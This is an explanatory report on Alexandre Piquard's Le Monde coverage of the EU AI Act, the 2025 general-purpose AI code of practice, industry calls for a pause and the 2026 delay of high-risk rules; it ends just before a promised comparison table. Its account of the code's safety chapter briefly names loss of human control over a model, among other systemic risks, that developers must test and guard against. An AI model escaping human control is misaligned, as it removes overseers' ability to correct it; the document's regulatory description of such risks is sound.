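# Alexandre Piquard's reporting on the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI

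## Who is Alexandre Piquard, and what law was being put into force?

Alexandre Piquard is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence for the French daily Le Monde, mainly in its economy and business pages. His coverage includes the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to begin later, in stages, and officials still had to write much of the practical detail, which led to several disputes in 2024 and 2025. AI developers and their critics argued over a code of practice for large models, companies asked for a postponement, and the European Commission (the EU's executive) proposed simplifying the law when it had barely begun to apply. The French government wanted looser rules.

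Two articles under Piquard's byline bear on this subject:

- 24 October 2023: *De Bruxelles à Londres, des voies concurrentes pour réguler l’IA* ("From Brussels to London, competing ways to regulate AI"), a comparison of the AI Act with British, American and G7 initiatives.
- 9 February 2025: *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*, on the French president's announcement of 109 billion euros of private investment in AI.

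The list is certainly incomplete, since a daily newspaper reporter writes far more than two articles in sixteen months. Only the first article discusses the AI Act, and neither covers the code of practice, the requests for a pause or the simplification plans.

### What the AI Act regulates

The Act is structured like a product-safety law. It imposes duties on providers of AI systems and on organisations that use them professionally, and these duties increase with the harm a system could do. It can apply to companies outside the EU if they have users inside it. The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, or pure scientific research.

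The Act bans the uses in its top category. These include manipulating people's behaviour, "social scoring" (rating individuals by their conduct or personal characteristics) and real-time facial recognition in public spaces, which police may still use in some cases, such as a terrorist threat.

The category below banned AI is high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as sorting job applications, grading students, running critical infrastructure, or assisting police or courts. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a "conformity assessment" that it meets strict standards of quality, transparency, safety and human oversight. In many cases the provider carries out this assessment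 itself, which some legal scholars consider too weak.

The Act's requirements are broad, so it relies on harmonised standards, which are European technical documents setting out how companies can meet them. A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafts the standards. If a company follows a published standard, its product is presumed to comply. Companies must still meet the requirements when they have no standard to follow, but they have much less idea of what will satisfy an inspector.

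The law sets lighter duties for chatbots and for systems that generate images, sound or video, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or synthetic material. It sets no duties for spam filters, video games and most other applications.

This scheme sorts AI by use, which suits large language models badly because the same model can rank job candidates in one product and write birthday poems in another. So after ChatGPT became popular, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Their providers must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models have reduced duties.

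Both sets of rules can apply to a single product. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, the model's developer must give the firm documentation, and the firm must ensure that the tool meets the high-risk requirements.

A further layer adds safety duties for general-purpose models whose capabilities are great enough to pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Providers of these models must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from intruders. The threshold measures the computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to danger, but it is practical because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the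 finished model can do.

### The original timetable and the enforcers

The text adopted in 2024 spread the duties over three years.

| Date | What was to begin |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring |
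| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems that are safety components of regulated products |

An amendment in force since July 2026 has moved both high-risk dates. The August 2025 step went ahead as planned and imposed obligations on governments as well as companies. As that date approached, IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, noted that member states had to appoint their authorities by then and that the Commission was due to review the list of bans.

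Those national authorities enforce the bans, the rules for high-risk systems and most of the transparency duties. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models, so a developer such as OpenAI or Mistral answers to one supervisor for its models instead of twenty-seven. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a model they consider dangerous.

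Fines follow the same division. A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the ceiling is 15 million euros or 3%. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to that second ceiling, but it gained this power only in August 2026, a year after the duties themselves began. *Attachez vos ceintures*, a 2026 newsletter from CeSIA, a French group that campaigns on AI safety, says the Commission can also demand documents, have models evaluated and impose corrective measures. CeSIA worried that the Commission might not use these powers. The AI Office has at least sent several model providers formal requests for information about security testing, outside evaluation and the monitoring of risks after release, according to French Tech Journal's *La Machine 90*, which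 cites the trade publication L'Usine Digitale.

### How Piquard framed the choice in 2023

None of this was settled when Piquard compared the world's approaches to AI regulation in *De Bruxelles à Londres*. The article appeared on the day that EU negotiators hoped to reach a political deal on the Act, though they did not reach one until 9 December. A week after the article, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, was to host an international summit on AI safety. Later in November, the G7 countries were to continue the "Hiroshima process", the AI discussions they had begun in Japan in May. Piquard opens by likening politicians, who are racing to regulate and encourage AI, to the companies racing to lead in it.

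The article compares the initiatives by whether their rules are binding and how wide a range of risks they address. It presents the EU's rules as binding and general. Piquard describes the AI Act as the first large legislative project on AI in the world, with bans on some uses and obligations for others, such as checking the quality of training data and limiting discriminatory bias. The compromise then under discussion would have put obligations on the most important general-purpose models, identified by training computation or by the number of users or business customers in the EU. Piquard took this from a document cited by the French political news service Contexte. The final law kept the computation threshold and a duty concerning copyright.

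The British government's approach was non-binding and narrow. According to a draft summit declaration reported by the news site Euractiv, the government wanted to focus on deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and on the possibility of humans losing control of an AI. It also wanted an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC.

Piquard describes the G7's planned code of conduct and the voluntary commitments that large American companies had made to the White House as a "voie médiane" (middle way) between the approaches of London and Brussels. They are non-binding, like London's approach, but general, like that of Brussels.

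That classification is Piquard's own, and so is the sharpest remark in the article, that the British approach also matches the way the industry's giants talk. His evidence is that the summit was about "frontier" models, the word OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had used when they founded an association of developers earlier that year. This shows a shared vocabulary but not that the companies set the agenda, and Piquard doesn't claim that they did.

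Dragos Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the AI Act, told Le Monde that big companies have an interest in steering the conversation towards existential and distant risks, because this draws attention away from more immediate problems. He saw no contradiction between the summit and the Act, but thought voluntary commitments were not enough and cited social networks as the precedent. As one of the Act's negotiators, he had an obvious stake in arguing for binding law.

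Piquard quotes critics who found the rules for general-purpose models too strict and others who found them too weak. Numeum, a lobby for French digital companies, warned of a "carcan dangereux pour l'innovation" (a dangerous straitjacket for innovation), a worry that Piquard also attributes to President Macron and the French developer Mistral AI. Adrienne Williams of DAIR, an AI ethics research organisation, regretted that negotiators had weakened the Parliament's stricter version, which covered models of all sizes. In June 2025, after the negotiations had ended, the law firm DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act’s entry into application* (2025) still described a split between those who praised the Act's guardrails and those, including some member states, who saw overreach and heavy burdens.

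The article closes with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who called the debate on existential risk premature while no system came close to a cat's intelligence. He also feared for open-source models, which Meta published.

Two of the people quoted, Tudorache and LeCun, object to the focus on extreme risks, for quite different reasons, and nobody is quoted defending it at any length. The case for it comes from a leaked draft, an op-ed mentioned in passing and open letters that Piquard calls "alarmistes". A reader would finish the article with more reasons to doubt the London agenda than to support it. But this imbalance is weak evidence of what Piquard thinks. A short piece in the business pages of a French newspaper will tend to draw on French companies and European lawmakers, and Piquard also reports that European leaders, including the French digital minister Jean-Noël Barrot,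 were going to the summit because they considered it complementary to the AI Act.

Piquard returns to the idea of a race in the February 2025 article, which appeared a week after the Act's bans took effect and a day before an AI summit in Paris. He reports Macron's claim that France had found its equivalent of Stargate, the 500-billion-dollar American data centre project, and contrasts it with warnings about the electricity supply. He judged that the sums involved suggested a contest of power with the United States and China, and risked blurring the summit's message about "frugal" AI. The article also discloses that Xavier Niel, whose company Iliad was among the investors, is a shareholder in Le Monde.

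### Does the "middle way" describe the later EU code?

The code of practice that the AI Office published on 10 July 2025 looks at first like a European member of Piquard's middle group. It is voluntary and fairly general, with chapters on transparency and copyright as well as safety.

The EU code differs from the White House commitments in what happens to a company that refuses. Declining to join the White House commitments broke no law. Under the AI Act, a developer that doesn't sign the EU code must still provide the documentation, the copyright policy and the training-data summary, as well as the evaluations and incident reports if its model is above the threshold. It has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls the code a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance but not a "safe harbour", a legal term for a guarantee of protection.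 Signatories still have to carry out the code's commitments.

French official language uses different terms for the two kinds of text. The G7 document Piquard reported on is a "code de conduite", while the European Commission (2025), in a letter to the French Senate that August, calls the EU's a "code de bonnes pratiques". The senators had raised concerns about this optional code and about the template for the compulsory summary of training data.

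So the 2023 scheme describes the form of the EU code but not its legal effect, understandably, since the article was written twenty-one months before the code existed. The scheme also had no example of binding rules that apply only to the most powerful models. The compromise Piquard described that October was already moving toward such rules, and the Act now includes them as its duties for models with systemic risk.

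## What does the code of practice ask of AI developers, and why was it disputed?

Piquard's February 2025 article does not mention the code, which was then between its second and third drafts. It names two developers that later signed the code, OpenAI and Mistral AI, but only as builders of data centres. Mistral was planning one in Essonne, south of Paris, for several billion euros.

### How the code was written

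The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. Companies, academics, rights holders, civil society groups and officials from member states also took part. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, puts their number at over 1,000, and DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) puts it at nearly 1,000.

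Work on the code began on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025, and participants sent comments and met in working groups after each one. The participants had no vote, and the chairs decided what to change, so a participant could comment on all three drafts and still find little of its position in the final text.

Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), parts of civil society accused the drafters and the AI Office of giving American technology companies privileged access. Others praised the openness of the process but found it too fast and too technical to follow. The imbalance comes partly from the Act, whose article on codes lets the AI Office invite model providers and national authorities to take part in the drafting, while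 civil society, academics and other industries "may support the process". That makes the workshops lawful, but it hardly answers the complaint that the companies had more say than anyone else over their own rules.

Under the Act, the code should have been ready by 2 May 2025, but the AI Office missed that date. The Office held a last plenary meeting on 3 July. In *AI Act*, written for the French news site Electron Libre, Szczepanski (2025) reported that nearly a thousand participants heard the code presented there but still did not get the text. The Office published the code a week after the meeting. Szczepanski called this only a "pre-publication", because the Commission and the member states had yet to approve the code and were not expected to do so before mid-August. They approved it on 1 August, one day before the duties began.

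Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, attribute the delay partly to growing criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. Both have a stake, since Laura Caroli helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules. But the politics had certainly changed during the drafting. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the code had to clarify a law from the Commission's previous term, while the new Commission had made simplification and competitiveness its priorities. Clarifying the law conflicted with simplification because turning broad legal duties into technical instructions makes rules longer.

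### The transparency chapter

The shortest of the three chapters consists mainly of the Model Documentation Form, which a signatory fills in for each model. The form covers the model's architecture and size, how the developer trained it, the type and origin of the data, the computing power and energy used, and the licence and permitted uses. The signatory must keep the form up to date and store old versions for ten years.

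The form marks who may see each entry. Companies that build products on the model receive one part, and the developer must normally give them any further information they need within 14 days of a request. The AI Office and national authorities can request the rest. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, welcomed the form in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. It explained that the form serves two audiences because regulators need the information to check compliance, while product builders need it to meet their own duties under the Act.

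The code does not require signatories to share the form with the public and only encourages them to consider publishing parts of it. Chatham House lists this among the main disputes, saying that civil society groups and academics asked for more openness about how models work and for better communication with the public.

The public does get a summary of the training data, which the Act requires whether or not a company signs the code. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025) dates the Commission's template for this summary to 24 July, two weeks after the code. Under the template, developers list the large datasets they used and, for material collected from the web, the top 10% of domain names by volume of content (less for small companies). A newspaper could therefore learn that a developer had collected a lot from its site, but not which articles.

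The chapter does not address labelling AI-generated text and images. Piquard (2023) had noted that both the European and American texts would require developers to make such content detectable. The Act places that duty in a separate article on chatbots and synthetic media, which this code does not cover.

### The copyright chapter and the rights holders

EU copyright law already allows companies to copy works for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections. The company must have lawful access to the work, and the rights holder must not have opted out in a machine-readable form. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for respecting these rules, and the chapter describes what the policy should contain.

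A signatory commits not to bypass paywalls or other technical protections when it collects material from the web. It excludes sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent infringers. Its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, must obey robots.txt files, which list what crawlers may not take from a site, and other widely used opt-out signals. The signatory also takes measures to stop its model from reproducing protected works, forbids infringing uses in its terms, and names a contact person for complaints from rights holders.

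Rights holders had objected to the third draft, in which several of these commitments were promises of "reasonable efforts". In late March 2025 a coalition of authors, performers and producers declared that it could not support the text. Two French record-industry associations, SNEP and UPFI, published the declaration. SNEP's *Déclaration conjointe des titulaires de droit sur le 3eme projet de code* says the draft breached EU law and ignored the legislators' intention. UPFI (2025) adds that the draft misread copyright law and lowered the Act's own requirements, which in practice would stop creators from enforcing their rights. The French Coalition for Cultural Diversity's *European Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence* similarly objected that the draft turned strict obligations into simple commitments. The French Senate and culture ministry shared some of these worries.

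The chairs met only some of the rights holders' demands. In the final text, developers promise to avoid piracy sites, rather than just make reasonable efforts to avoid them, but the promise covers only sites that an authority has already identified. The final text also drops the third draft's request that developers find out whether datasets from others respected opt-outs. That is a serious gap for rights holders, because a developer can obtain much of its training data without running a crawler. A broad coalition of creators' organisations rejected the final package on 30 July.

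The creators thought the chapter fell below existing law, but Google feared that the chapter or the Act would go beyond it. When Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, it warned against "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, as Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports. Both views were possible because European courts had hardly begun to rule on how the data-mining exception applies to training AI, and a voluntary code can't settle that question. The dispute has continued in the European Parliament, which adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026. The European Commission welcomed the resolution in its formal response, *Suite donnée à la résolution non législative du Parlement européen* (2026).

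### The safety and security chapter

This chapter is far longer than the other two and applies only to models with systemic risk. It has ten commitments, most of which form a sequence.

The developer starts by writing a safety and security framework, a standing document that sets out how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. For each model it then identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory:

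- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The developer studies each risk by testing the model and by modelling how harm could come about. It compares the results with limits it set beforehand, usually defined by what the model can do, for example guide a novice through making a known pathogen. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add protections, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then assess the risk again. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

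Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, at least by insiders and outside attackers not working for a state. After release, it monitors for serious incidents. It has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

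The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* notes that the chapter formalises practices that some of the largest developers already followed, such as publishing safety frameworks and "system cards", the reports that accompany new models. Companies that find a prescribed method unsuitable may use another if they can show that it is at least as safe. This partly answers the criticism that the code would fix today's testing methods in law. But developers still set their own limits on acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge those limits, but the code sets no numerical threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release.

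Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had shared responsibility for the Act with Dragos Tudorache, objected to the code's choice of risks. In March 2025, he and other negotiators of the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The third draft had made it optional for companies to consider large-scale discrimination and several other threats to fundamental rights and democracy. The lawmakers argued that a code should not narrow a law that Parliament and governments had agreed on. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports their argument, since it expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole.

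The final version is stronger on this point. Signatories must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society when they draw up their list, in addition to the four compulsory risks. But the developer still decides whether, say, discrimination by its model amounts to a systemic risk, and can leave it out of the later steps if it concludes that it doesn't.

### Which chapters apply to which model?

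The Act sets no computing threshold for general-purpose models, but the guidelines of 18 July 2025 do. Under these guidelines, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes systemic risk at a threshold a hundred times higher, 10^25 operations.

Developers can estimate the training computation of a typical language model by multiplying the number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens gives

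6 × (5 × 10^10) × (10^13) = 3 × 10^24 operations.

This is thirty times the lower threshold and less than a third of the upper one. The transparency and copyright chapters cover this model, but the safety chapter does not. If the developer releases it as open source, the Act also waives the documentation duties but still requires a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

Training a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold of 10^25. All three chapters now apply, even if the developer releases the model as open source. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. It may argue that its model is not dangerous despite the computation used. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

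Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is 10^24 operations for the smaller model here and 10^25 for the larger. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so these companies usually stay outside the rules.

### What a signature is worth

Commentators disagree about whether signing the code creates a presumption of compliance with the Act. Mondaq's *AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, refers to a "presumption of compliance" for signatories, and the Center for AI Safety expected regulators to assume that companies following the code also follow the Act. DLA Piper finds no such presumption, and the Act supports that reading. It grants a presumption of conformity to providers that follow a harmonised standard. Until such a standard exists for general-purpose models,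 providers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker than a presumption.

Signing still has considerable practical advantages. On its official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. The AI Office checks whether they follow the code instead of examining each company's own method, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently.

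A company that does not sign the code has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act. The guidelines suggest a "gap analysis" comparing those measures with the code, so even a company that rejects the code may end up working through it line by line. It can also expect more requests for information. Mondaq reports that the Commission had announced stricter controls for non-signatories.

Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* argues that the Commission wanted companies to sign because it was under pressure to show that the AI Act did not hinder innovation, and widespread signing was the best available proof. But the Commission would also regulate the companies whose signatures it wanted. This makes it easier to understand why critics suspected it of weakening the text to please them, though it doesn't prove that it did, and the safety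 chapter remained demanding.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

The European Commission's current list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe. An older copy of the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28. Eight small organisations, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, are no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, has joined. The Commission gives no reason, but the change makes little difference to the code's reach because no large developer has left. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the main Chinese developers, appear on neither list.

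xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to develop the Grok models, signed the safety chapter alone. It objected to the rest, and especially to the copyright provisions, as overreach. Because the chapters are separate this is allowed, but xAI must demonstrate in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code. On 18 July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He argued that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. European companies had also objected, asking for a pause two weeks earlier, but Meta was the only large American developer of general-purpose models to announce that it was rejecting the whole code.

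The second ground has some substance. The Act's rules for general-purpose models require a copyright policy and the reporting of serious incidents "without undue delay". The code adds details that those rules do not contain, such as a list of piracy sites and a two-day deadline for reporting incidents. Whether such details are clarification or new law depends on the measure, and Kaplan did not name any in his statement. The first ground is harder to accept, because refusing to sign leaves Meta with the same duties and no agreed way of meeting them. Refusing may still be reasonable for a company that expects to dispute what the Act requires, since it avoids promising more than a court might later demand.

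### Where enforcement stands

The AI Office said that in the first year, before the Commission could impose fines, it would treat signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith and would help them meet the rest. That period ended on 2 August 2026.

The powers in force since then let the AI Office escalate gradually. It can open a discussion with a provider and then formally request documents. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider for breaking the rules, refusing access or giving misleading information. The formal requests for information that French Tech Journal reported come early in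 this sequence and do not mean that the Office suspects the recipients of a breach.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was released in July 2024 and which Meta says took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the original model's life. A company could therefore argue that a version released in 2026 is still an old model if it builds on a base from before August 2025, and that it has until August 2027 to comply. If every release counted as a new model, the delay would matter little, because developers replace their models so quickly.

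## Why did companies ask for a pause, and what did they get?

In June and July 2025, while the AI Office was finishing the code, companies asked the Commission to postpone the duties that the code explains. The Act was already in force, and companies argued mainly that they could not obey rules whose technical details did not yet exist. In Piquard's 2023 article, when the law was still under negotiation, the French lobby Numeum had instead attacked its content.

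### Who asked, and for what

Governments were discussing a delay before the main company appeals. At a ministers' meeting in Luxembourg on 6 June, Poland, which then chaired the Council of the EU (where national governments adopt laws), promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, reported that Czechia proposed a two-year delay. The EU had already used a "stop-the-clock" directive in April 2025 to postpone companies' sustainability reporting duties, less than two months after the Commission proposed the directive.

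On 26 June CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, urged EU leaders to pause the AI Act. It warned that a rushed start would endanger Europe's AI ambitions, according to InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*. The duties for general-purpose models were due to start five weeks later, and the code was already eight weeks late.

A week later, in an open letter of 3 July, the heads of large European companies asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and three commissioners for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission could less easily attribute this request to American lobbying.

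RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 signatories: 46 companies, three associations and the EU AI Champions Initiative, the industry group behind the letter. This mix probably explains some of the confusion in the press over how many signed. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) gives 46 executives, the law firm Pinsent Masons gives 50 business leaders, and SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), which draws on the Financial Times, gives 44. Most of the companies, such as Airbus, Carrefour and Lufthansa, are better known for using AI than for developing large models, so the high-risk rules probably mattered more to them than the rules for general-purpose models.

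The executives objected to "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex EU regulations" rather than the Act's principles, and pointed out that the code had still not appeared. They wanted the two-year pause to give companies time to prepare and to let the EU simplify the rules further. The second aim went beyond preparation, so it gave critics grounds to suspect that a pause would lead to a rewrite of the rules.

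Mistral AI signed this letter and then the code, as did Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. The two signatures are consistent, because the letter was about when the duties should begin and the code is about how to meet them. Once the Commission had refused a delay, Mistral had to comply from 2 August, and signing the code was the easiest way to show that it did. Still, Mistral's signature on the code weakens the letter's case for delaying the model rules. The executives had asked for two years, yet one of the few signatories that builds such models committed to the code within weeks of seeing it. The AI Office's promise of a lenient first year may have made that easier.

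### Could companies comply without the standards?

The argument about missing guidance is much weaker for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. On 3 July model developers had neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines, but by 18 July they had both. That left them only two weeks to read and apply the documents, which might justify a few months' grace but hardly two years.

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's end-of-April 2025 deadline for the standards by a wide margin, so the gap lasted for high-risk systems. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must use training data that is "sufficiently representative", but the Act does not say how many older applicants, or applicants with disabilities, the data must include. Without a standard, the firm has to invent its own method for deciding. It then risks a fine if an inspector disagrees, or the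 cost of redoing the work when the standard appears.

National governments were late too. Some products need a certificate from an independent testing body, which a national authority must first approve. Until the authority approves a testing body, even a well-prepared manufacturer may be unable to comply. The preamble to the amending law, set out in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Train de mesures omnibus numérique sur l'IA* (2026), gives both delays as reasons for the change and concludes that they made compliance more burdensome than expected.

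But late standards did not make a postponement inevitable. In *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, CeSIA points to Article 41 of the Act, which allowed the Commission to write its own provisional technical rules, called "common specifications", in certain situations, including a missed deadline. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity as under a standard. Writing them would have taken time, and the result might have been worse than standards drafted by engineers. But the Commission had fifteen months between the missed deadline and August 2026, so CeSIA's objection is reasonable. The group also fears that the postponement will encourage requests for more.

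Critics of a pause worried about the people the rules would protect. On 9 July 2025, 43 associations, including the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. Discrimination law and data protection law still apply to a job applicant in 2027, but the applicant usually has to suspect unfair treatment before either is of much use. The AI Act, by contrast, makes the developer look for bias before selling the system.

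The delay will also matter after the duties begin, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless the developer later makes significant changes to their design. The amendment moved this cut-off along with the duties. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without it ever having to meet the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

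### How the Commission moved from refusal to proposal

In early June, Henna Virkkunen had already said that parts of the Act could be postponed if companies did not get the standards and guidelines soon enough. Later that month she promised a decision by late August, IAPP reported. Her offer was narrower than the letter's request because it was conditional and covered only parts of the law.

The day after the letter, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier sounded much firmer. "There is no grace period, there is no pause," he told journalists, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. His reason was that the dates are part of the Act. The Commission cannot suspend them and can only propose an amendment, which Parliament and the Council must then adopt. The duties for general-purpose models were a month away, which left almost no time for that.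 Regnier did say the Commission was considering putting the code into practice at the end of 2025, although signatories could use it from August.

In a speech in Brussels on 16 September, about six weeks after the model duties began, Mario Draghi called for a pause in the next stage, the high-risk rules, until their drawbacks were clearer. Draghi is a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's programme. He said that the first rules had taken effect without major complications and that the code had clarified developers' responsibilities. His request went further than asking for time until the standards are published, because an inquiry into drawbacks may have no obvious end.

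The Commission was also under pressure from the United States, whose vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked "excessive" European regulation in February. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), published eleven days before the proposal, describes the planned pauses as a response to intense pressure from big technology companies and the US government.

The proposal of 19 November was part of a wider programme to cut companies' administrative burdens, which the Commission had promised earlier in 2025 to reduce by 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies. One of its methods is the "omnibus", a package that amends several laws at once. The Digital Omnibus also covered data protection and cybersecurity, with the AI Act changes in a separate bill. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the package is only a first step, and a "fitness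 check" of the combined effect of all EU digital laws comes next. *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a report from the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, accepts simplification as a legitimate aim but has a chapter on the method headed "simplexification".

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. Once the Commission decided that standards or other adequate support existed, the duties would begin six months later for listed uses such as hiring and twelve months later for regulated products. Even without that decision, they would begin by 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The maximum delay was 16 months, as Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains.

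This design followed the companies' own argument closely, since the rules would wait only until the standards were ready. But companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and a company that wanted a later start would have benefited if the committee worked slowly. The final dates limited that risk.

The Commission wanted people to see the changes as minor, but it had little success, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application*. "Simplification is not deregulation", a Commission official said in Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025). Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quotes Agustín Reyna, the head of BEUC, calling the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". CCIA Europe welcomed the delay but complained in the same article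 that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold for systemic risk or changed how far the copyright rules reach outside Europe.

CCIA's disappointment is evidence against Reyna's description, at least for the AI bill. The postponed rules apply to makers of recruitment software, lifts and medical devices as well as technology giants, and the bill did not change the largest developers' duties for their models. But the critics were right that pressure had an effect. The Commission ruled out any pause in July, then proposed one in November. Either late standards or lobbying could explain the change, and the order of events does not show how much each contributed, especially since several governments, including France's, also wanted a delay.

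### Parliament and governments fix the dates

Parliament and the Council had to finish negotiating before 2 August 2026, or the high-risk duties for listed uses would have begun on that date, as originally planned. A report by the French Sénat describes the negotiations as conducted "au pas de course" (at a run). Until they ended, companies could not be sure whether they had months or more than a year to prepare, so the attempt to reduce uncertainty temporarily increased it.

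Members of the European Parliament replaced the Commission's mechanism with fixed dates, as a summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* shows. They used the two dates that the Commission had set as the latest possible. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council announced a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The high-risk rules had been due to apply six days after that.

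Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they don't depend on whether the standards are ready, which was the reason for the delay. If the standards are ready in early 2027, companies still have until December. If the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them, and companies will be able to ask for another postponement for the same reason as in 2025.

### What three companies gained

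The table compares when the main duties begin for three kinds of AI. The lift's date in the middle column is based on the assumption that the two-year stop would also have covered product rules due in 2027. An assumption is needed because the letter mainly concerned the dates in 2025 and 2026.

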